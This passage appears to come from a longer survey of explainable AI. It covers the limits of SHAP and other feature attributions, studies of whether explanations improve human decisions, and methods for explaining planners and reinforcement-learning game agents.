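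The theorem extends this to models with many features. Someone uses the attributions to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near a given case, such as whether risk rises or falls with income. "Specificity" is the probability of a correct answer when one behaviour is the true one, and "sensitivity" is the probability when the other is. Both refer to the worst case among all the models under consideration. The theorem states that

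specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. No rule that uses only the attributions can guarantee anything better.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the comparison data must include values further away. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and almost any way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not. If the bank knew that risk followed a straight line, it could calculate the slope from the total difference of 0.40, and the ambiguity would disappear.

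This result is about worst cases, so SHAP could still work well on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the right answers by changing the feature slightly and running the network again.

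SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they examine the model's behaviour near the input being explained. None did well on images, but the experiments tested individual pixels, and most users would ask about larger regions.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain entry criteria had no effect on the survival results. The values alone could not establish this conclusion, though the theorem doesn't show that it was false.

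Users can still get reliable answers by running the model repeatedly. For example, the bank can enter a higher income to see whether it would help. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs guarantee a given accuracy if the limit on how quickly the output can change is known. In their example, the user wants at least a 90% chance of detecting whether input changes of up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs are enough for one feature, but checking ten features together takes about 20,000 because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

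Gradients are also accurate for sufficiently small changes, and many methods work for linear models. But the commentary *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023) points out that the known guarantees tend to cover simple cases in which people hardly need an explanation.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scoring features one at a time can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated. It also proves a positive result for scoring groups of features. In a picture of a bird, for example, the whole beak could get one score, since a single pixel means little on its own.

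### The dispute over Shapley scores

Other critics argue that SHAP can get the importance of features wrong even when the software calculates Shapley values exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that for some models and predictions, Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

One definition of relevance uses logic. Some sets of an input's feature values guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if removing any value from it would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if its value is in at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

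An invented model that sets interest rates is enough to show the problem:

| | Has an account | No account |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 5% | 5% |
| No guarantor | 4% | 8% |

A customer with a guarantor and an account pays a rate of 5%. Anyone with a guarantor gets this rate, with or without an account, so the guarantor is relevant to her rate and the account is not. Suppose the four combinations of having or lacking a guarantor and an account are equally common, and SHAP averages over them. The average rate is then 5.5% for all customers, 5% for those with a guarantor and 4.5% for those with an account.

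Adding the guarantor first lowers the expected rate by 0.5 points, but adding it after the account raises the rate by 0.5, so its Shapley value is zero. Adding the account first lowers the rate by one point, and adding it second changes nothing, so its value is −0.5. SHAP therefore gives all the credit to the account, which made no difference to this customer's rate.

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it is meant to measure how the expected rate changes as someone learns more about the customer, and learning that she has an account does lower that expectation. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), by the critics, reports this objection and answers that a zero for a crucial feature would mislead a decision-maker whatever its technical meaning. The calculation is correct, but a customer who reads "guarantor: 0" will probably think she could give up her guarantor and keep the same rate,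 when it would fall to 4%.

In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé argue that their earlier negative results do not rule out using Shapley values to explain AI, and they propose a new definition of SHAP scores. As Sundararajan and Najmi had shown, the scores depend on the value that a method assigns to each set of features. In the interest-rate example, a method could assign 1 to any set that guarantees the 5% rate and 0 to all others. The guarantor would then get a score of 1 and the account 0.

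*Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on explaining database query answers, also accepts the criticism and suggests other measures based on Shapley values. The difficulty is that showing a set of facts guarantees an output can take a lot of computation, because it means checking that no combination of the remaining facts would change that output. Huang and Marques-Silva thought efficient exact methods were unlikely even for some restricted kinds of model.

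*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the criticism from classification to models that predict numbers, and criticizes SHAP's growing popularity. A July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, presented a corrected version of SHAP called nuSHAP. Critics have proved that SHAP can produce badly misleading scores and have collected many examples, but the proofs and examples don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

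### Rudin's case for interpretable models

One response to the difficulty of verifying explanations of black-box models is to stop using these models for important decisions. Rudin argues that trying to explain them is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm, for example in healthcare and criminal justice. Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate explanations to make a biased model look fair.

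*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar argument and traces the problem to the field's history. Machine learning developed largely for tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing online advertisements, where a single mistake does little harm. Developers then used the same kinds of model for decisions in which one mistake can be serious, usually without trying to build an interpretable model. The article argues that a black box is probably never necessary for these high-stakes decisions.

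Krishna and colleagues' results for tabular data offer little support for the usual objection that black boxes are more accurate, although the researchers themselves write that deep neural networks often outperform simpler models. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression and a neural network both had an accuracy of 84%. On German credit data, logistic regression reached 74%, the neural network 70%, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 75%. The credit models were tested on only 200 applicants, so these small differences may be due to chance, and the researchers did not try to find the best possible model of each type. Still, a bank that wants a black box for such data should first have to show that it performs better.

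Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images, sound and language. A loan application consists of facts that already mean something to a person, such as income. To use an image, a model must first combine thousands of pixels into shapes and objects, and no one knows how to write those combinations on a points card. No one has built a model that people can read in full and that writes text or code as well as a large language model.

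Rudin replies that researchers can design more interpretable networks for images, and her examples include computer vision. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, an image classifier designed to produce maps of how much each patch of a picture contributes to the result. The maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised HiT's weights, so it passes the test that Guided Backpropagation failed in 2018. But a map of which patches counted towards "tiger cat" reveals much less than a fully readable model would, because a neural network still works out what each patch contributes.

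## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

A faithful explanation can show the loan officer what the model relied on, but he still has to decide whether to follow the model's advice. To study whether explanations help him, researchers may measure how much he trusts the model, how well he understands it, or how often his final decisions are right. He could like the explanations and learn to predict the model's output for any applicant, yet still lend to the wrong people. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), most studies with human decision-makers still focus on trust and reliance, and few measure how good the decisions are.

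### Wrong advice and the right benchmark

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is right, reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. If the model is right far more often than they are, their accuracy still rises, so the explanation appears to have improved their judgement when they are only deferring to the model more often.

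Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that earlier successes fitted this pattern. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own, barely better than chance, and 74.6% of the time with a model that explained its answers. But the model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so leaving the decisions to it would have been more accurate still.

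A stricter benchmark is therefore the better of the person alone and the AI alone:

accuracy together > max(accuracy of person, accuracy of AI)

Researchers call passing this test complementary performance, or synergy. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) accept the easier test of beating the person alone where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They add that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes.

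### Seeing inside the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the prediction. The groups saw the same prediction for nearly every flat, so differences between their estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

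Participants who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its output, so transparency improved understanding. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact version as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, because its estimates for ordinary flats were more accurate than theirs. In the first experiment they also reported more confidence in the transparent model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this did not show in their estimates.

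The researchers included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation as calculated from the published statistics, but it appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

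The researchers suspected that seeing the model's weights distracted people from noticing that a flat was unusual. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those shown the weights corrected its mistakes as well as those who weren't. In the fourth, a red message warned some participants that the combination of rooms was unusual, which nearly eliminated the difference between the two groups. A bank could do both by having loan officers record their own view first and by flagging applicants unlike those in the training data.

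These results complicate Rudin's case for readable models, since being able to read a model did not help people catch its errors. However, the participants were members of the public, and they saw one kind of model doing one task. The researchers found the weights more useful than the participants did, because they used them to work out which strange flats would fool the model. That work is closer to a developer's job than to a loan officer's.

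### More agreement, same accuracy

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the model and unaided people were about equally accurate, so that accepting every answer from the model would not make people much more accurate. They recruited 1,626 participants online. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

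Everyone who had help from the model saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, either LIME or one of the researchers highlighted the words that supported the answer. (Ribeiro, a co-creator of LIME, was on the team.) For the LSAT, the researchers supplied a short argument for the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw a LIME explanation were right 88% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. On the book reviews and the LSAT, the model's help also raised accuracy, but explanations again added no significant gain.

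On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall figures. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes on books were about reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the model less.

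They also tried giving people arguments for the second most likely answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model's top answer less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who rejects a wrong answer to an LSAT question still has to find the right one among the other three.

Participants still liked some of the explanations. In the beer review task, 70% of those who saw this version with highlights chosen by a person said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A company that measured only satisfaction would have concluded that the explanations worked.

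### The result across 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported the differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

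Explanations made almost no difference to either comparison:

| | Against the better of person and AI | Against the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| Without an explanation | −0.21 | 0.65 |

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. With the same kind of help, the combination did worse than the AI alone at detecting fake hotel reviews, where people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, people will find it harder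 to improve on the AI's results as models overtake them at more tasks.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the field should pay less attention to explanations. That may go too far, because the table compares experiments with different tasks and participants. Bansal's study is a cleaner test because people did the same task with and without explanations. The analysis also groups all kinds of explanation together, so a kind that works could go unnoticed among many that don't. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few studies to detect such differences.

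The review of 106 experiments calls instead for more research on dividing tasks between people and AI. In one experiment it describes, software classified the images on which it was estimated to be more accurate than a person, and sent the rest to people. This gave 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Only three of the 106 experiments tried a fixed division of this kind, and in one of them people did better on their own.

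### The cost of checking

Perhaps people accept wrong advice because checking it is too much trouble. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefits. A person can accept the advice, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. Checking is attractive only if it takes much less effort than doing the task. In many earlier experiments it didn't take much less, since reading an explanation of an answer about a text may take as long as reading the text.

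They tested this with 731 people who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. It explained each suggestion by highlighting a route from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route did not change over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which are easy to solve by eye, but in mazes of 50 by 50 it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. In mazes of the size in between, the estimate was in the same direction but too uncertain to count as an effect. The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contain the same route but are tedious to follow, and people given them accepted as many wrong answers as people given no explanation.

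Two further results fit the theory. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. Over-reliance fell to zero when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people took part in that version.

The maze tasks favoured the theory because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake that anyone could recognise. LIME's highlights on a beer review don't expose wrong answers in this way. The experiments show that an explanation can reduce over-reliance, which earlier work had given reason to doubt, but not that the explanations most products supply will do so.

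*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalizes this idea, claiming that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper lists 29 results from earlier experiments, including the mazes. In the five where the explanation made the answer verifiable, the person and the AI together beat either alone. In the other 24, they did so only three times, and in those three cases they had also done so without explanations.

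The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows checking is partly a matter of judgement. Predictions made in advance would be a better test, and Fok and Weld offer one. Suppose a person has to decide which of three exits is nearest. They expect that highlighting a route to one exit would help little, because the person can't compare it with the others, but that showing the shortest route to each exit would help.

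A simple calculation shows how much checking could be worth. Suppose a person recognises every correct answer from the AI and solves the remaining cases himself. If the AI is right with probability a, he is right alone with probability h, and their mistakes are independent, then

accuracy together = a + (1 − a) × h

With the maze figures of 80% and 83.5%, this gives about 97%. Even an AI that is right only 10% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. A person who can't tell good answers from bad ones can only decide whether to trust themselves or the AI on average, and will do no better than the more accurate of the two.

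Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether it lets people check the AI's answer. For example, a valid route through a maze proves that the exit is reachable, however the AI found the route. But a developer looking for the cause of the AI's mistakes would still need to know what it had actually done.

### A birthplace, a film review and a loan

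Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the system answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence about his birth in an encyclopedia article. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia needs only that sentence to check the answer. If the system had instead highlighted a sentence about Munich, where the family later moved, the reader would see that it did not support the answer.

Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that a model wrongly labels positive. The software highlights praise for the special effects at the start of the review. The model may well have relied on that praise, but the reviewer later complains about the characters and calls the film terrible. To find that out, the reader has to read the whole review, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

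The refused loan applicant is an even harder case. SHAP attributed her high estimated risk mostly to her income. The loan officer can check the income on file against her payslip and catch the error if the bank has the wrong figure. But if the figure is right, he is no closer to knowing whether she would repay, and he can't find out by reading further because repayment depends on what happens in the future.

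Seeing a model's reasons can sometimes help people spot a bad decision. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor should be suspicious. Fok and Weld think such cases are uncommon, since models often make bad decisions for plausible reasons. A model can also make a correct diagnosis for a bad reason, and the doctor may then reject it.

Loans also illustrate a problem with the usual definition of over-reliance. Suppose a model recommends two applicants with identical files, and one repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who accepted both recommendations relied on the model appropriately for the first applicant and too much for the second, although he couldn't have told them apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge his strategy by whether he followed the model in the kinds of cases where he could expect it to do better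 than he would.

### Experiments with language models

A large language model can write out an argument for its answer, which many people will find easier to follow than a list of scores, and which may also be more persuasive. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that explanations from language models can make people rely on the models more, while statements of uncertainty can reduce that reliance. One study it cites found that people respond more to whether a model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct.

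*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes a 2025 experiment in which a language model's help improved people's accuracy on LSAT questions by 10%. But when the researchers made right and wrong responses equally likely, people with the model's help were 4% less accurate than the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had found the same pattern in older experiments, where people gained from the AI's help but did not outperform it.

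*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is more encouraging. It also used LSAT questions, on which the model alone was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answer were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for those who saw explanations written by experts and 72.5% for those who saw explanations written by a language model. This last group also recovered from the model's wrong answers most often, so they weren't simply agreeing with it more.

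The 72.5% result beats the model, but it may be only a modest gain over unaided people, who got 67% on a different set of LSAT questions in Bansal's pilot study. The 72.5% also seems to come from a small sample, probably fewer than a hundred people judging by the published statistics. If the finding holds up, Fok and Weld's table will need some revision, because it lists arguments about LSAT questions among the explanations that do not allow checking. A good argument might let a reader check each step against the question, though Bansal's participants did not benefit significantly from expert-written arguments. One good result on one test is not enough to reverse the earlier findings, but it is a reason to study written arguments separately from highlighted words and feature scores.

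Other researchers are trying to train models to give explanations that lead to better decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such explanations on people judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The researchers randomly assigned 693 participants to explanations from one of four models and collected 7,455 judgements. In a pilot, the explanations from some training methods seemed to push people towards answering "human". That bias makes people more accurate on texts written by people and less accurate on texts written by AI, so the analysis allows for a different effect on each. All four groups saw explanations, so the experiment can show which training method works best but not whether people would have done as well without an explanation.

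## How were autonomous agents explained before language models?

A loan decision is a single output, but a delivery robot chooses a series of actions, and the reason for one action may lie many steps ahead. Researchers worked on explaining such agents well before "agentic AI" was a common phrase. Van Lent's 2004 training game explained the behaviour of simulated soldiers, and DARPA's autonomy challenge concerned simulated vehicles that learned to act. Other researchers worked on planners, programs that find a sequence of actions from a written description of the task.

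### Forcing the alternative

People write the model that a planner uses. They specify the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, along with each action's preconditions (what must be true beforehand), effects and cost. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, preferably one with a low total cost.

Fox, Long and Magazzeni argue in *Explainable Planning* (2017) that putting the steps of this search into plain English rarely explains anything. Users learn nothing from hearing that an action brought the robot closer to its goal. In a long plan, a user who asks "Why did you do that?" may have missed a later action that depends on this one. In a short plan, the user more likely means "Why did you do A, when I would have done B?", the contrastive question that Miller described. To answer it, software follows the plan up to the disputed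 point, inserts B, has the planner complete the plan, and compares the result with the original.

Suppose a robot has to take one parcel to a laboratory and another to an office, then finish at its charging point. The trips take this long:

| Trip | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Depot to laboratory | 5 |
| Depot to office | 4 |
| Between laboratory and office | 6 |
| Laboratory to charging point | 8 |
| Office to charging point | 3 |

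The planner sends the robot to the laboratory first, in a plan that takes 5 + 6 + 3 = 14 minutes. The user asks why it didn't start with the office, which is nearer. If the robot has to go to the office first, the best plan takes 4 + 6 + 8 = 18 minutes. The first step is a minute shorter, but the robot finishes at the laboratory, far from the charging point. Comparing only the first steps would have favoured the user's choice.

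The comparison is less useful if the planner just undoes the user's action, because it then shows how long a pointless detour takes rather than a real alternative. If the user asks why the robot didn't first enter a side corridor a minute away, the fastest continuation may be to turn round and follow the original plan, for a total of 16 minutes. Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding the planner to return to the point where the user changed the plan. The planner could still rejoin the original plan a few steps later, so they would also let users insert several actions and ask again.

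The user may also care about something other than time, such as battery power. Fox and colleagues propose re-evaluating both plans by the user's measure. If her plan is better by that measure, the explanation is that the planner was minimising something else.

Knowing that an alternative plan takes longer may not tell the user why. In an example with two planetary rovers, the planner had the first rover sample a rock, and the whole plan took 53 time units. When Fox and colleagues ruled this out, the second rover did all the work and the plan took 63. They then asked why the second rover had to do everything, and required the plan to include the first one. The planner added a drive by the first rover that achieved nothing. When they instead required the first rover to achieve one of the goals, the planner failed to find a plan. The first rover could not reach the soil site and did not have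 the right camera, so the rock was the only job it could do. Finding this reason took three questions, and the researchers had to rewrite part of the model by hand.

Plans also need explaining while a robot carries them out. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose software kept a list of the facts the rest of its plan relied on. About 215 seconds into a mission, the vehicle observed that there was no route between two points on its map. The plan had the vehicle travelling between them at 401 seconds, so the software could report which fact had changed and which later action was now impossible.

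Contrastive questions have remained central to this research. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) proposes a wrapper that turns a user's question into a new planning problem and passes it to the existing planner. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still lists contrastive explanation among the popular approaches. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) reports that such explanations of a robot's behaviour improved understanding and trust and reduced mental effort in a study where 100 people recruited online assessed them.

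### Correcting the user's picture of the task

The delivery robot's user may not accept the figure of 18 minutes. Suppose she remembers a three-minute passage from the laboratory to the charging point but doesn't know that it has closed. She would then calculate that starting with the office takes 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 minutes, so the robot's 14-minute plan would look like a mistake. She needs to hear that the passage is closed.

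Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this model reconciliation. They criticise earlier planners for explaining a plan only in terms of the planner's own model, which they compare to a soliloquy. In their approach, the planner has one model of the task and the person another. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model, and a complete explanation makes the plan optimal in the corrected model:

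C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

Here π is the robot's plan, M′ is the person's model after the corrections, C is the cost of the plan in that model, and C* is the lowest cost of any plan in it. The software looks for the smallest set of corrections that meets this condition. That set would include the closed passage but not a new door elsewhere in the building that doesn't affect the plan.

Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before moving, or it may topple over. A user who doesn't know this thinks tucking in the arm is a wasted step. The shortest explanation is to tell her that moving requires a tucked arm, but this can stop being enough when she learns more. If she later finds out that the robot must also crouch, she will expect a separate crouching step, because nobody told her that tucking the arm also lowers the body.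 Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that remains valid whatever else she learns about the model.

The method assumes that the software already has the person's model, in the same format as its own. In practice, the software would have to infer what she believes, and if it inferred wrongly, the explanation could correct a mistake she never made. Computing the explanation can also be slow. In a block-stacking problem, finding the shortest complete explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three places. With ten differences, it took between 48 seconds and nearly two hours.

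A correction can make a plan look optimal without being true. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the planner's own model, and they point out that the planner could otherwise produce explanations it "knows are not true". But a user who hears only the explanation can't check whether the software follows this rule.

The group then tested the idea on people. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a second paper with the same main title, used a mock search-and-rescue mission in which rubble had made the human commander's map out of date. In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained its routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Those with no limit on length mostly marked every difference, while those who had to be brief mostly gave the shortest complete explanation, as the software would.

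Another 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. Most of those who asked for an explanation judged correctly. However, the published results do not compare them with people who had to judge the same routes without an explanation. The results therefore show that people can use such explanations, but do not show how much the explanations help.

People also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was the best one on their own map. The theory assumes that people can find the best plan themselves, so under it such a route needs no explanation. The robot can avoid some questions by taking the route the commander expects, but in this study those routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best routes.

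### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind DARPA's simulated vehicles, produces agents without a written plan. Each reward is a number, high for good results and low or negative for bad ones. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation, to make the total reward as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less:

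total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number below 1. If the delivery robot earns 10 points for a parcel and γ is 0.99, a parcel it delivers 100 steps from now counts for about 3.7 points.

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. A developer can record which action the network selects in any situation, but the network might not contain a goal, a map or a list of rejected alternatives that a person could read.

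### Saliency maps for game-playing agents

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), a DARPA-funded paper, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues applied saliency maps to agents that play old video games. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. They made one map for the choice of action and another for the network's estimate of future reward.

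Their agent for Pong, a simple tennis game, beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But while the agent was setting up the shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked because this opponent always behaved the same way.

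To check their method, the researchers trained some agents on screens with extra pixels that revealed what an expert player would do, and others on screens where those pixels held random values. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the maps showed that the first kind relied on the hints. They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind. The share who picked the agent without useful hints as the more robust player rose from 35.5% to 58.1% when the videos included the maps. The survey was small, but unlike in most tests of explanations, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the flaw.

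The maps also helped with debugging. An agent playing Ms. Pac-Man was not tracking the ghosts it should have avoided, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it.

### Testing the stories

Most users of saliency maps don't know the right answer in advance and have to interpret what they see. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

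Atrey and colleagues tested such explanations by turning them into predictions. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel. The obvious explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the maps should also highlight a tunnel in a different part of the wall. Using a version of the game that let them move the bricks, ball and paddle, the researchers found that the highlight did not reliably follow the tunnel.

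This result counts against the interpretation that the agent was "aiming at tunnels", but not necessarily against the map. The agent might have learned to respond only to a gap in one particular place, and a faithful map would then fade when the gap moved.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps highlighted the score on the screen. When the researchers reset the displayed score at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, the agent did worse, typically because it died early, but the score was highlighted about as strongly as before. The same map can therefore accompany quite different behaviour. The researchers also thought the maps highlighted enemies when they came close to the player. Across 1,000 frames, they found little relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency.

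Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour and forming hypotheses about it, but not for explaining it. They trained their own agents on two games, so their results do not refute what Greydanus and colleagues reported about different agents. The check with the planted hints shows that researchers can use a map to find a real fault.

Agents raise a further problem that image classifiers do not. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that in some agents each output combines the value of the current situation with the value of one action. An enemy highlighted on a saliency map may mean that the agent is in danger whatever it does, or that the enemy is a reason to move left rather than right, and only the second meaning would answer a contrastive question.

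### Causal explanations

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues tried to answer "why" and "why not" questions about an agent that plays StarCraft II, a game in which players build bases and armies. They first drew a graph of which quantities in the game affect which others, and through which actions. For example, building supply depots affects the number of depots, which affects the number of army units, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. As the agent trained, the software used the agent's experience to estimate the strength of each effect.

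To explain an action, the software follows the graph from that action to the reward and reports the immediate effect and the final goal. To explain why the agent did not take another action, it compares the two actions' paths through the graph and reports where they differ. If a user asks why the agent did not build barracks, the software replies that building supply depots is more desirable because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

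In the user study, 120 people in four equal groups watched clips of the agent playing and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one:

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detail | 10.20 |
| Which quantities an action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The standard causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation and than the older method in the third row, but the more detailed version did not. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching. The causal explanations had no significant effect on trust. That need not be a failure, since the researchers suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

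A weakness of this method is that the explanation comes from a model of the game, not from the agent's neural network. The method assumes the agent chooses actions to reach the goals in the graph. If the network had chosen supply depots because of a quirk in its training, the software could still give the same sensible reason. Madumal and colleagues tested how well their causal model predicted the agent's next action. The simplest version was right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 57% to 84% of the time in five other standard tasks. Even a correct prediction doesn't prove the reason is correct. People also have to draw the graph in advance, which was feasible here because the researchers had reduced the game to nine quantities and four actions.

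Later work supports the concern about faithfulness. *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency* (Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan, 2026), a paper for the European Conference on Information Systems, evaluated explanations of reinforcement learning agents, both with people and with tests that need no users. The latter revealed problems with the faithfulness of causal explanations.

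In the part of their study with human participants, Heinrich and colleagues compared how useful people found descriptive, generative and causal explanations. The results for predicting an agent's behaviour differed from those for understanding it. This matters for studies such as Madumal's, which measure understanding by correct predictions. After watching the delivery robot for a week, an employee could predict that it would visit the laboratory first without knowing that the charging point affects that choice.

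### Why planners are easier to explain

A planner can work out what would follow from an action without the robot taking it, as when it calculates the 18-minute route. To test a different action with a learned policy, a developer has to force that action in a simulator or in the real world and let the agent continue. The result shows what this policy would do next, which may be far from the best continuation, so a user's suggestion could look bad only because the agent handled it badly.

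People wrote the planner's model, so it also uses terms they understand, such as parcels, rooms and minutes. A policy that learned from a screen takes in pixels, and Atrey's team had to translate the highlighted ones into "tunnel" and "enemy". Madumal's team had to supply the causal graph. Either translation can be wrong even when the policy has no fault.

Users can also check a planner's explanation without knowing how the search worked, as they could with the highlighted routes through a maze. For example, anyone with the table of trips can add 14 and 18 minutes.

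These explanations depend on the planner's model being correct. If the office door is locked but the model has it as open, the explanation will accurately describe the planner's reasoning but be wrong about the building. Some questions are hard to answer even with a correct model. Fox and colleagues note that when no plan exists, it is extremely challenging to turn an exhaustive search into a short argument. Someone also has to write the model, which is practical for a few rooms and two parcels but much less so for everything a coding agent might find in a large program.

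## Why do explanations of single predictions fall short for language-model agents?

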